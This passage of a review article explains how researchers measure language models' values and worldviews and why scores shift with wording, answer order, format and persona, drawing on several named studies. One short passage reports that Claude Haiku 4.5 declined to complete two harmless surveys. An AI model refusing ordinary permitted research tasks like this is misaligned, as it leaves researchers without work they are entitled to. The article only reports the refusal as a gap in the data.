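# Measuring the values and worldviews of language models, and how stable the measurements are

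## What values and worldviews mean for a language model, and what a measurement must show

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text it is given. People now ask these models for advice and let them act on their behalf, so researchers are trying to measure what the models favour and what they take the world to be like. They borrow questionnaires from psychology and political science, write moral dilemmas, adapt association tests, and classify the values expressed in models' ordinary output. These methods have produced many results, but the results are disputed. A model's score can change when a researcher changes the wording of a question, the permitted answers or the role the model plays, so part of any score may come from the test.

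Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model puts honesty above loyalty. She can ask it to agree or disagree with the statement "It is right to tell the truth even when it hurts a friend". She can describe an employee whose friend has padded an expense claim, and make the model choose between telling the manager and keeping quiet. Or she can write as that employee and ask for advice. The model might agree with the statement, choose silence, and then advise the employee to give the friend a week to repay the money, which the two-way choice didn't allow. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the model can agree with a general statement without giving anything up, while the two-way choice makes it sacrifice either honesty or loyalty and the request for advice lets it suggest a compromise. But the researcher would have reported that the model puts honesty first if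 she had used only the statement, and that it puts loyalty first if she had used only the two-way choice.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) report in *STONIC* how the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash responded to a situation involving a possible divorce. When the model rated five ready-made responses one at a time, it gave its highest rating, 4.5 out of 6, to focusing on personal growth and building a support network. When it compared the responses in pairs, it chose a different one in all eight of that response's comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce lawyer, a plan and a way to regain control. The researchers draw a narrow conclusion from each result. The high rating, for example, shows that the model endorsed a response in isolation, but doesn't guarantee that it will choose that response over another.

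The *elicitation* is the whole procedure a researcher uses to ask for, obtain and score an answer. An *artefact* is a feature of the result that comes from that procedure and not from the model's response to the content. The expense-claim question is a *forced choice*, because the model must pick a listed option and cannot decline or answer "it depends". Researchers distinguish a model's *stated preference*, which is the answer it gives when asked in the abstract, from its *revealed preference*, which is what it chooses in a concrete case.

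### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If a question permits only "A" or "B", the model's *answer probabilities* are the probabilities it assigns to those two letters before one is drawn.

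A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Take a model that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. At temperature 1 it answers A in 60% of runs, at 0.5 in about 69%, and at zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, in all of them. Repeated runs at zero therefore agree, but they hide how strongly the model favors its answer. For example, a model with 0.51 on A and a model with 0.99 on A both answer A every time. Chetvergov and colleagues used temperature zero and one draw per question. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave each of their two surveys to eight models ten times, with one of the surveys at 0.7 wherever the model allowed it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not accept a temperature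 setting.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning also varies by chance. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written.

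Training shapes the answer probabilities in two broad stages. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant with a certain manner and certain rules. A model's *persona* is the character it takes on through this training or through its instructions. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, often to give the model a role ("You are a tax accountant"). The training stage matters for measurement. Fourteen of the fifteen base models that Chetvergov and colleagues tried gave almost no usable ratings because a model that only continues text is unlikely to answer in the required phrase, so the missing ratings are not evidence about the models' values.

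### Values, worldviews, attitudes and stances

A *value* is a priority that would guide a model's judgments and choices across many situations, such as putting honesty before loyalty. Many studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security and benevolence. A *worldview* is a set of general beliefs about what the world, people and society are like, such as whether the world is safe. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable leaning towards something, often a group of people. A *stance* is the position a model takes on one question or issue.

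Stances are the easiest of these to record but the weakest evidence for anything more general. A model that opposes banning cars from a city centre may prioritise freedom of movement, assume that city officials are incompetent, or be biased against cyclists. Only further questions can distinguish between these explanations.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also distinguish a worldview from a persona. They say the standard assistant persona consists mainly of the model's beliefs about itself, such as what it is for and how it should treat the user. They imagine two models with the same helpful persona, but one believes human nature is good and the other believes it is selfish. When a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly, the first encourages forgiveness and the second advises caution. This hypothetical example assumes that a model's survey answer about human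 nature is related to the advice it gives, and that assumption needs its own test.

### What it means to say that a model believes something

Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "believes" and "thinks" tempt people to see these systems as more human than they are. Researchers who measure beliefs mostly respond by using the word in a functional sense. In this sense, a model believes something to the extent that ascribing the belief to it helps explain and predict its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to mark this restricted sense. Values can be treated the same way. A researcher may ascribe "honesty over loyalty" to a model if doing so predicts its choices in cases she has not yet tested.

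The researcher is then ascribing a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in certain ways across a range of circumstances, including some that never arise. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a family of philosophical theories on which believing or desiring something is having suitable dispositions. Some versions include dispositions to have conscious experiences, but the measurements require only the narrower versions, which leave those out.

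This can look too cheap, since almost any behaviour fits some story told afterwards. Smolin and Wilder took the worry seriously enough to build a test around it. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. A single number can encode any pattern at all if the rule that links it to the answers is flexible enough, so they fixed a simple rule for yes-or-no decisions:

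logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β above zero.

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β are constants fitted for each question. Under this rule, a stronger belief can only make a "yes" more likely. With this restriction, the predictions for the most capable models put 80% to 95% of comparable pairs of answers in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions for weak models were much worse.

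So the claim that a model has beliefs in the functional sense can be false, and for weak models it partly is. But the beliefs in question concern matters of fact with a yes-or-no answer, and a model that holds a steady view about a patient's kidneys may hold none about loyalty.

Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a language model's beliefs belong to the trained model, to a persona, or to one conversation. Chalmers favours attributing them to an entity tied to a conversation. Researchers cannot settle this by giving a questionnaire once in a conversation with no earlier messages, which is one reason they repeat questionnaires with the model in different roles.

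### Reliability and validity

Nobody can observe a value directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how social scientists infer such things, called *constructs*, from what they can observe. The inference rests on assumptions. For example, using income to measure a person's social and economic position assumes that the two match, so it ranks an artist with a fortune and a small income too low. People who forget the assumptions treat the proxy as the construct itself. This mistake is easy to make with language models, where "scored high on a benevolence questionnaire" quickly becomes "is benevolent".

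Jacobs and Wallach start from an ordinary measurement, a person's height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error:

reading = true height + error.

Errors that fall evenly on both sides of zero are *noise*, and the average of many readings approaches the true height. If the ruler is missing its first two centimetres, every reading is two centimetres too high. This kind of error is *bias*, and averaging more readings doesn't remove it. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites, which both men and women overstate, men more often and by more. Psychologists use the term *socially desirable responding* for the general habit of giving the answer that makes a good impression instead of the one that describes usual behaviour.

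Random variation in a language model's sampled answers is noise, which averages out over repeated runs. A preference for whichever option comes first is bias, and it remains if the options are repeated in the same order. Researchers can sometimes make bias average out by varying its cause. Lopez-Sola and colleagues reshuffle the options on every call of their worldview survey, and Chetvergov and colleagues show each pair in both orders.

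*Reliability* is the extent to which a test gives the same result when it is repeated or reworded. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. They also caution that a score can change because the construct itself has changed. If a language model answers differently in the role of a tax accountant, the test may be unreliable, or the role may have changed what the model is disposed to do.

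*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different measures of the same thing. This agreement is weak evidence of validity when the measures share a flaw. Two crime-risk scores will tend to agree if both count arrests as crimes, and two agree-or-disagree questionnaires will give similar results for a model that tends to agree with any statement. *Predictive validity* is success in predicting something outside the test. A values questionnaire would have it if it predicted what the model does when a user brings it a real conflict.

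Free text needs a *scorer*, a person, program or second model that decides which values the text expresses. The scorer is also a measuring instrument, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as scorers.

### When a difference between two models means something

A test can compare models only if the differences between them are large relative to the variation within one model. In this invented example, two tests score how strongly a model favors honesty over loyalty, from 0 to 10, and models A and B take each test five times.

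| Invented scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steady test | 6, 7, 6, 7, 6 | 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 |
| Erratic test | 2, 9, 6, 10, 5 | 0, 7, 3, 1, 6 |

On both tests A averages 6.4 and B averages 3.4, a gap of three points. On the steady test, each model's scores typically differ from its average by about half a point, and A scores higher than B in every pairing of their runs. On the erratic test, the scores typically differ from the average by about three points, which is as large as the gap between the models. B scores higher in six of the 25 possible pairings and ties in one, so someone who ran the erratic test only once on each model could easily publish the reverse ranking.

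A test that gives steady scores may still fail to measure values. Suppose agreeing with any of its statements favours honesty, and the researcher rewrites them so that agreeing favours loyalty over honesty. If model A tends to agree with what it reads, its honesty score falls from 6.4 to 3.6, and if model B tends to disagree, its score rises from 3.4 to 6.6. Each model averages 5.0 over the two versions, so the original difference between them came from how readily they agree. An estimate of the variation within a model therefore has to include rewordings, reorderings and changes of format as well as repeated draws. Statisticians have a formula for dividing a score's variance among these sources.

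In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' worldview survey, two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. Every model's answers differed less between its own runs than from other models' answers, so the survey distinguishes the models, though not by a wide margin. Claude Opus 5 gave different answers across runs to 5% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash to 21%. These figures cover repeated sampling and reshuffled answer options, but not reworded questions. The researchers tested rewording only on their other, shorter survey, where the scores barely changed.

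### Unstable answers in people, and three hypotheses

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard of consistency that people don't meet. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People's first answers also predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did, which is hard to explain if they were gradually changing their minds. On the most abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power, the answers were consistent with a minority holding fixed opinions and everyone else answering at random. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on such matters but answered anyway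 to oblige the interviewer.

Critics replied that people do have stable attitudes but that vague questions measure them poorly. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both views and argued that most people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. They cited a Cold War experiment in which 37% of respondents would admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

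Researchers still debate why people's survey answers are unstable. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if people had answered by flipping a coin. Better wording hardly helped, because correcting bias doesn't remove noise. A correction that shifts both answers the same way leaves the difference between them unchanged. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in people themselves.

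Instability alone, then, does not set models apart. Models are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can ask the same question thousands of times in fresh conversations that carry no memory of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore test three hypotheses about any value or worldview that a study reports.

- **A stable disposition seen through noise.** Averages over many wordings should settle down, different kinds of test should agree, and a change of role should matter little. This corresponds to the critics' view of human opinion.
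- **A disposition that depends on the role.** Answers should hold steady within one persona and shift in a predictable direction when the system prompt or the conversation changes it. Zaller and Feldman's theory is the nearest human relative, though a loose one, since their respondents remain the same people throughout.
- **No settled disposition.** Answers should follow the wording, the order and the format, and a score from one format should fail to predict behaviour in another. This is Converse's view of the people who answered at random.

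The hypotheses can all be true of one model, as Converse thought they were of one electorate. A model might answer consistently when asked whether to help someone build a weapon, but almost at random when asked whether loyalty outranks honesty.

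## Surveys written for people and given to models

Psychologists and political scientists have spent decades writing questionnaires that measure people's values numerically, and many researchers who study language models start with one of these. A questionnaire consists of *items*, usually short statements, each with an answer scale, such as six steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To give an item to a model, a researcher puts the statement and the scale into a prompt and converts the reply into a number.

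Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models the Primals Inventory, the shorter of their two surveys, which has 18 items about what kind of place the world is. They sent each item in a separate call, so the model had no memory of its earlier answers, and had it reply with one of six fixed phrases. A program then searched the reply for the phrase and scored it from 0 to 5. The program had to look for "disagree" before "agree", because "disagree" contains "agree". Some items are *reverse-worded*, which means that agreeing with them counts against the belief, so the program reversed their scores, turning a 5 into a 0, before averaging the items. Reverse-worded items give some protection against a model that agrees with whatever it reads.

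*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) puts all 57 items of a values questionnaire into one prompt. A model that answers everything in one session can fit its later answers to its earlier ones, much as a person can. It can't do this when each item is sent in a separate call, so consistency across the items is then harder to dismiss.

Some models refuse to answer surveys. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to complete either of Lopez-Sola and colleagues' surveys, so it has no scores. On the longer survey, the researchers discarded any reply that their program couldn't read and asked again, up to eight times. The published scores therefore cover only the occasions when a model answered.

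### Treating a model as a population or as a person

A researcher who has thousands of answers from one model has to decide whether to compare them with one person's answers or with a population's.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, treated the model as a population. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and compared a model's answer probabilities with the shares of people who had chosen each answer. Their measure rests on the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the average number of steps along the answer scale that one set of answers would have to move to match the other. For a question with N options,

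similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1).

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to many countries. It measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which depends on how much two distributions of answers overlap and ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement on a four-step scale, a model that always answers "agree" gets a similarity of 2/3 on the Wasserstein measure, and one that always answers "strongly disagree" gets 0. On the Jensen–Shannon measure, the two models score the same because neither ever gives the answer the people gave.

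Both papers found that the models of the time resembled some groups much more than others. Those models are out of date, but the method is still in use, and it can score a model that answers at random above one that answers consistently. Suppose a public splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6 on the Wasserstein measure, while a model that flips a coin scores 0.9. The second model's answers are closer to the population's, but this doesn't show that it shares the population's values, since it may have no view on the question.

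### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. Political scientists use ten of its indicators to place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal freedom.

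In June 2026 *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 frontier models. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long excerpts from the analysis, reports that most models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner along with the Western liberal democracies, and generally further into it than those countries. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly every country. Two models from the same laboratory, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis.

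One result gives some reason to think that the survey measures something real about the models. *The Economist* included Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie rated God as extremely important, answered that it was very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain, and expressed more support for law and order than any frontier model did. If survey answers were only artefacts, there would be no reason to expect a model trained on old text to answer like the people who wrote it. The same reasoning applies to earlier research, reviewed in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), in which GPT models answered a moral foundations questionnaire more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere.

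Each country's point on the map is an average over more than a thousand people, many of whom lie far from it. A model that lies beyond Sweden's point may therefore still be close to many Swedes.

Answers to single questions also show how much a model's position on the map leaves out. Why Evolution Is True quotes the models' responses to the claim that people who become very rich usually deserve their success. Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed outright. DeepSeek based its answer on how many rich people inherited their money, so it may disagree with Grok about the facts rather than about whether effort deserves a reward.

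### A questionnaire that a model wrote

Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, wrote their own questionnaire, based on Cultural Theory. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky developed this theory to explain why people worry about different dangers. It sorts people's attitudes to society into four worldviews: hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. Li and colleagues divided each worldview into eight parts to form what they call the Social Worldview Taxonomy. Hierarchy, for instance, includes obedience to authority and dependence on rules, and fatalism includes belief in fate and social helplessness. The questionnaire has 20 statements for each part, 640 in all, which a model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

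GPT-4o did most of the writing. It produced the statements under one set of instructions and rated how well each fitted its part of the taxonomy under another. It then checked each statement for clarity and rewrote those that failed either check. Human experts later judged all 640 statements and found that 98.0% matched the intended worldview and 99.7% were clear. Egalitarian statements had the lowest match rate, at 93.1%.

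Li and colleagues also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether the items on a scale rise and fall together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score),

where k is the number of items. All four worldviews scored above 0.99, against the usual threshold of 0.70. This sounds better than it is, because alpha grows with the number of items. If the items vary equally and the average correlation between two of them is r, then α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Each worldview has 160 items, so a feeble average correlation of 0.1 would already give an alpha of 0.95. The reported figures imply correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The statements do go together, then, but alpha cannot say why. If some models agree more readily than others with any statement at all, the items will also rise and fall together.

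The researchers gave the questionnaire to 28 models and reported detailed results for nine: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM2.5-20B and Phi-4. All nine are at least a year and a half old.

| Worldview | Central idea | Lowest and highest average among the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | Power and resources should be shared fairly | 4.22 to 4.56 |
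| Individualism | People should choose for themselves and answer for the results | 3.90 to 4.21 |
| Hierarchy | Society needs authority, rules and fixed roles | 3.44 to 3.69 |
| Fatalism | People can do little to change their circumstances | 2.57 to 3.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models favour equality and individual freedom, are lukewarm about hierarchy, and generally reject fatalism. The claim about fatalism is too strong, because only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored far below the neutral point of 3. InternLM2.5-20B and Phi-4 scored slightly above it.

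Every model also agreed, on average, with three worldviews that Cultural Theory treats as rivals, which is odd. A general readiness to agree would produce this. Researchers who use Schwartz questionnaires correct for that tendency by *centring*, which means subtracting a respondent's average over all items from each score, as Rozen and colleagues do. GPT-4o's four averages have a mean of 3.82. Subtracting it leaves +0.71 for egalitarianism, +0.31 for individualism, −0.13 for hierarchy and −0.88 for fatalism. GPT-4o's approval of hierarchy disappears, but the order of the worldviews stays the same. A general readiness to agree can't explain that order, because a model that agreed equally with everything would score zero on all four.

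Li and colleagues then sorted the nine models into six "personas" with names such as "Co-operative Optimist" and "Structured Institutionalist". Nine models are too few for six groups to show much.

Three of the groups contain a single model. The statistical procedure compared solutions with two to six groups and selected six, the maximum allowed. The scores used to form the groups also conflict with the models' average responses. InternLM2.5-20B became the "Disillusioned Egalitarian" because it had the highest egalitarianism score in the statistical model, yet it agreed with the egalitarian statements less than any of the other eight. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with them most and had the lowest score. The sign of such a score is a matter of convention, and reversing it would produce this pattern. Until someone explains the conflict, the average responses are safer evidence than the personas.

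### Whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive

The Primals Inventory has an advantage over the 640-item questionnaire because models' scores can be compared with those of 5,171 adults.

| Scale | A high score means that the world is | Items | Human average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | cooperative and free of serious danger | 6 | 2.88 (0.91) |
| Enticing | abundant and worth exploring | 7 | 3.83 (0.77) |
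| Alive | animate and full of intention | 5 | 3.01 (1.15) |
| Good | good overall | 15, shared with the other scales | 3.35 (0.73) |

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, which shows how unusual a model's score would be for a person. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 2.0 on Alive would be (3.01 − 2.0) / 1.15 = 0.88 standard deviations below the average person. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the model would score lower than about four people in five.

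Between November 2025 and October 2026, Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4.1 nano), Grok 4.3, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On average, the eight models scored below people on all four scales, with the widest gap on Alive and the narrowest on Enticing. Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on Good, Safe and Enticing, while GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest scores on Good and Safe. The four gaps are not independent, because 15 of the 18 items count towards both Good and another scale. The human averages come from volunteers, mostly American and English-speaking, so they may not represent people in general.

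The scores change little when the researchers repeat or reword the test. Over ten runs, a model's scores varied less than the models differed from one another. The researchers then paraphrased all 18 items, which also guards against the models having memorised the published questionnaire. Across the 32 average scores (eight models on four scales), the original and paraphrased versions correlated at r = 0.99.

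The 0.99 correlation overstates a little how stable the scores are under rewording. Every model scored highest on Enticing, so part of the correlation comes from differences between the scales, which could persist even if rewording changed how the models ranked. The average change of 0.15 points is more informative. It is between an eighth and a fifth of the standard deviation among people, so wording is unlikely to explain a large gap between models and people, though it might change the order of two models with similar scores. The paraphrases kept the six-step scale, so they don't test the effect of changing the format.

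The longer survey asks the model to choose between positions instead of rating how much it agrees with them. Each of the 42 questions covers one topic, such as what makes an action right, and lists the positions a person might take. There are 119 positions in all. The model selects one position per question, or several where allowed, and gives a reason. Lopez-Sola and colleagues score each position by the share of the ten runs in which the model selects it.

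All eight models agreed every time on 53 of the 119 positions. That count includes positions that no model ever chose, so one question that all the models answer the same way adds all of its options to the total. The models all described people as equal and interdependent, human nature as the product of both biology and environment, the social and political order as unjust, and life as worth living. They disagreed most about topics including whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, endorsed collectivism.

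No human scores exist for this survey, so we can't tell whether its results are bleak or cheerful by human standards. The optimistic answers about whether life is worth living make the low scores on the Primals Inventory harder to interpret, although the two results can be consistent, since many people believe both that the world is dangerous and that life is worth living.

### The claim that models lie outside human variety

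Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models have values of their own, and that these values cluster in a narrow region at or beyond the edge of what people believe. They call this "value crystallization".

The researchers took 242 items from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, and placed each in 625 imagined situations. The situations cover every combination of five levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. Each of the 106 models therefore received about 150,000 queries. The researchers converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 people who had taken the survey, into scores on the ten Schwartz values. Each person is one point in the resulting ten-dimensional space, and each model is a cloud of points, one for every situation.

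Zhang and colleagues report that the answers of 11 of 21 representative models varied less than those of the least varied national group. But this compares how one model's answers vary across situations with how answers vary between people. If one Portuguese woman answered the survey in 625 imagined situations, her answers would probably vary less than those of Portuguese people as a group. To show that models are less diverse than people, a study would need to compare the differences between models with the differences between people, or one model's variation with one person's.

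Lopez-Sola and colleagues make the better comparison on the Primals Inventory, where their eight models differ from one another less than people do. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the contrast, because each model's score is an average of ten administrations, which removes much of the noise, while each person answered once. Eight models that share much of their training data are also a small sample from which to generalize about language models.

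Zhang and colleagues also claim that models' answers differ from people's on average. The objection about spread doesn't affect this claim, and the results for these items evidently support it. A difference in averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance between models and national groups. The average distance between people was 0.527, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most extreme model, was 1.505 away from the average person.

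It is less clear that the models fall outside the range of human variation. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 95,000 people into five types. The centre of the rarest type, which covers about a tenth of them, is 0.691 from the overall human average. Six of the listed models are closer to the average than that, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The people answered as themselves, without imagining a hardship or a superior, so the situations given to the models may account for some of their distance from the average.

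The scoring raises further doubts. Five language models decided by majority vote which Schwartz values each item concerns, and four of them were also among the models being tested. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a unanimous vote, on an item about how important friends are in a person's life. All five models assigned it to stimulation (the love of excitement and novelty) and to conformity. Benevolence, which the researchers define as concern for the welfare of people close to oneself, seems a much better fit. The agreement shows that the scorers are reliable, but their answer is probably wrong. Stimulation is the top-ranked value for most of the commercial models in the study, and their stimulation scores may partly reflect how much importance they give to friends.

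An incorrect label would affect people and models alike if their scores were calculated the same way, but the printed formulas differ. The formula for models adds item scores with plus and minus signs, while the one for people averages item scores without signs. If the researchers calculated the scores as printed, some of the distance between people and models comes from this difference in arithmetic.

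Zhang and colleagues also say that models "swing" between answers on subjective questions while remaining "rigid" underneath. For their opening evidence, they had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guess which emoji belonged to a tweet. The models guessed five times per tweet at a temperature of 0.2, and the guesses changed on more than half of the tweets. The study measured rigidity by subtracting how often a model was right from how often it repeated its most common answer. The difference was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3, so both models often repeated a wrong emoji. This task has correct answers and doesn't involve values, so it cannot show that a model's values are rigid. The study's better evidence that models swing comes from the survey items, where their answers change with the imagined situation.

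### What a coherent profile shows

Li and colleagues take the distinct profiles of their nine models as a sign that each has a coherent worldview, but nine sets of random scores would also differ from one another. Rozen and colleagues use a more demanding test. They examine how the values relate to one another.

Rozen and colleagues used a 57-item questionnaire based on a later version of Schwartz's theory, which divides the ten values into 19. Each item describes an imaginary person, for example someone who cares about looking after those close to them, and the respondent rates their similarity to that person from 1 to 6. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with values that tend to go together in the same person next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. People who prize independent thought, for example, also tend to value novelty and to care less about conformity.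 Psychologists have found this pattern in hundreds of samples. Rozen and colleagues compared their results with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

Six models from before 2025 each completed the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. The models were GPT-4-0314, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. With the basic prompt, which contained only the instructions, the correlations between values did not resemble those in human responses.

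This result does not prove that the models' values were incoherent. A correlation between values can appear only if respondents differ in what they care about. If one woman took the questionnaire 300 times and always put independence well above conformity, her answers would still vary slightly at random, so her scores for the two values would be roughly uncorrelated. She would fail the test even though her priorities were coherent. The results from the basic prompt therefore show that 300 runs of a model do not resemble 300 different people, but they leave open whether the model resembles one person.

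The researchers then added a "value anchor", a sentence that told the model to answer as a person who cares about a particular thing, such as protecting nature or obeying all rules and laws. Across the anchors, both the ranking of the values and the correlations between them came much closer to the human pattern. The changes in the other values are more informative than the high score on the value named in the prompt, which the prompt asks for. A model told to answer as someone who cares about rules also has to infer how that person feels about novelty and independence, and these models did so roughly as people's answers would suggest.

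The models had evidently learned which values go together in people. But the same model could answer as a coherent rule-follower in one conversation and a coherent rebel in the next, so a coherent profile is weak evidence that the model itself holds those values.

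## Experiments that change the wording, order and format of the question

A survey might ask a model whether the rich are too highly taxed. A researcher can ask for its "view" instead of its "opinion", list "strongly agree" before "strongly disagree", or label the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D. These changes don't alter the question's meaning, so a model that responds only to the meaning should give the same answer every time. The researcher makes one such change at a time and counts how many answers differ.

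A count of changed answers needs a baseline, because a sampled answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, sent four small models each of the 40 items of a Schwartz questionnaire ten times with identical wording. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item, Qwen2.5-7B did so on 52.5% of them, and Mistral-7B never did. A new answer from GLM4-9B to a reworded item would be weak evidence that the wording mattered. Many researchers set the temperature to zero to remove this noise. Repeating the same prompt can also make a model look more stable than it is. After small changes to the prompt, Mistral-7B kept only about 21% of its original answers, while random picking on the six-step scale would match 17%.

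### Answers that follow the letter

The early experiments used models that are now out of date, but they showed what can go wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions ask, for example, about a person's sex, whether the person has health insurance, and whether she has given birth in the past year. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the letters A, B and so on, then repeated each question with the options in different orders. They defined a model's "A-bias" on a question with k options as

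A-bias = average probability of "A" over all orders − 1/k.

For example, a model might give A a probability of 0.8 when the options are "A. Male, B. Female", and 0.7 when they are swapped and A is "Female". Its average probability for A is 0.75, so its A-bias is 0.25. Its average probability for "male" is (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, whereas using only the first order would give 0.8.

All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in the smallest ones, those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Post-training didn't noticeably weaken it. Once the researchers averaged over the answer orders, the base models split their answers almost evenly on every question, although Americans split evenly on sex and very unevenly on whether they had recently given birth. The post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was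 closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

In these tests A always came first, so a preference for the letter can't be told apart from a preference for the first position. To separate them, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also shuffled the letters, so that some prompts began with "B. Male". The open models they tried had both preferences on most questions. The letter preference was more common, and the position preference declined more with model size. They suspected that models favour "A" because so many English sentences begin with it. When they replaced "B" with "I", which begins even more sentences, the small models switched to favouring "I". Labels of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter preference somewhat but strengthened the position preference, so the options still need to be shuffled.

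An even split is a reasonable reply when a language model is asked about "this person's" sex, so the census questions alone would show little about values. But the researchers found much the same pattern in the opinion surveys that Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues had used. This undermines part of what those surveys seemed to show, because a model that answers nearly at random will resemble whichever group is most evenly divided, as the coin-flipping model did in the earlier example. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were most like people who were poorer, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic. Those groups' answers were the closest to an even split. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom the models resembled least, were the furthest from one.

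### Forced and free answers to the Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. It has 62 statements, each with four response options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of them with prompts meant to make the model choose an option. They wanted to see how models would respond without such prompts.

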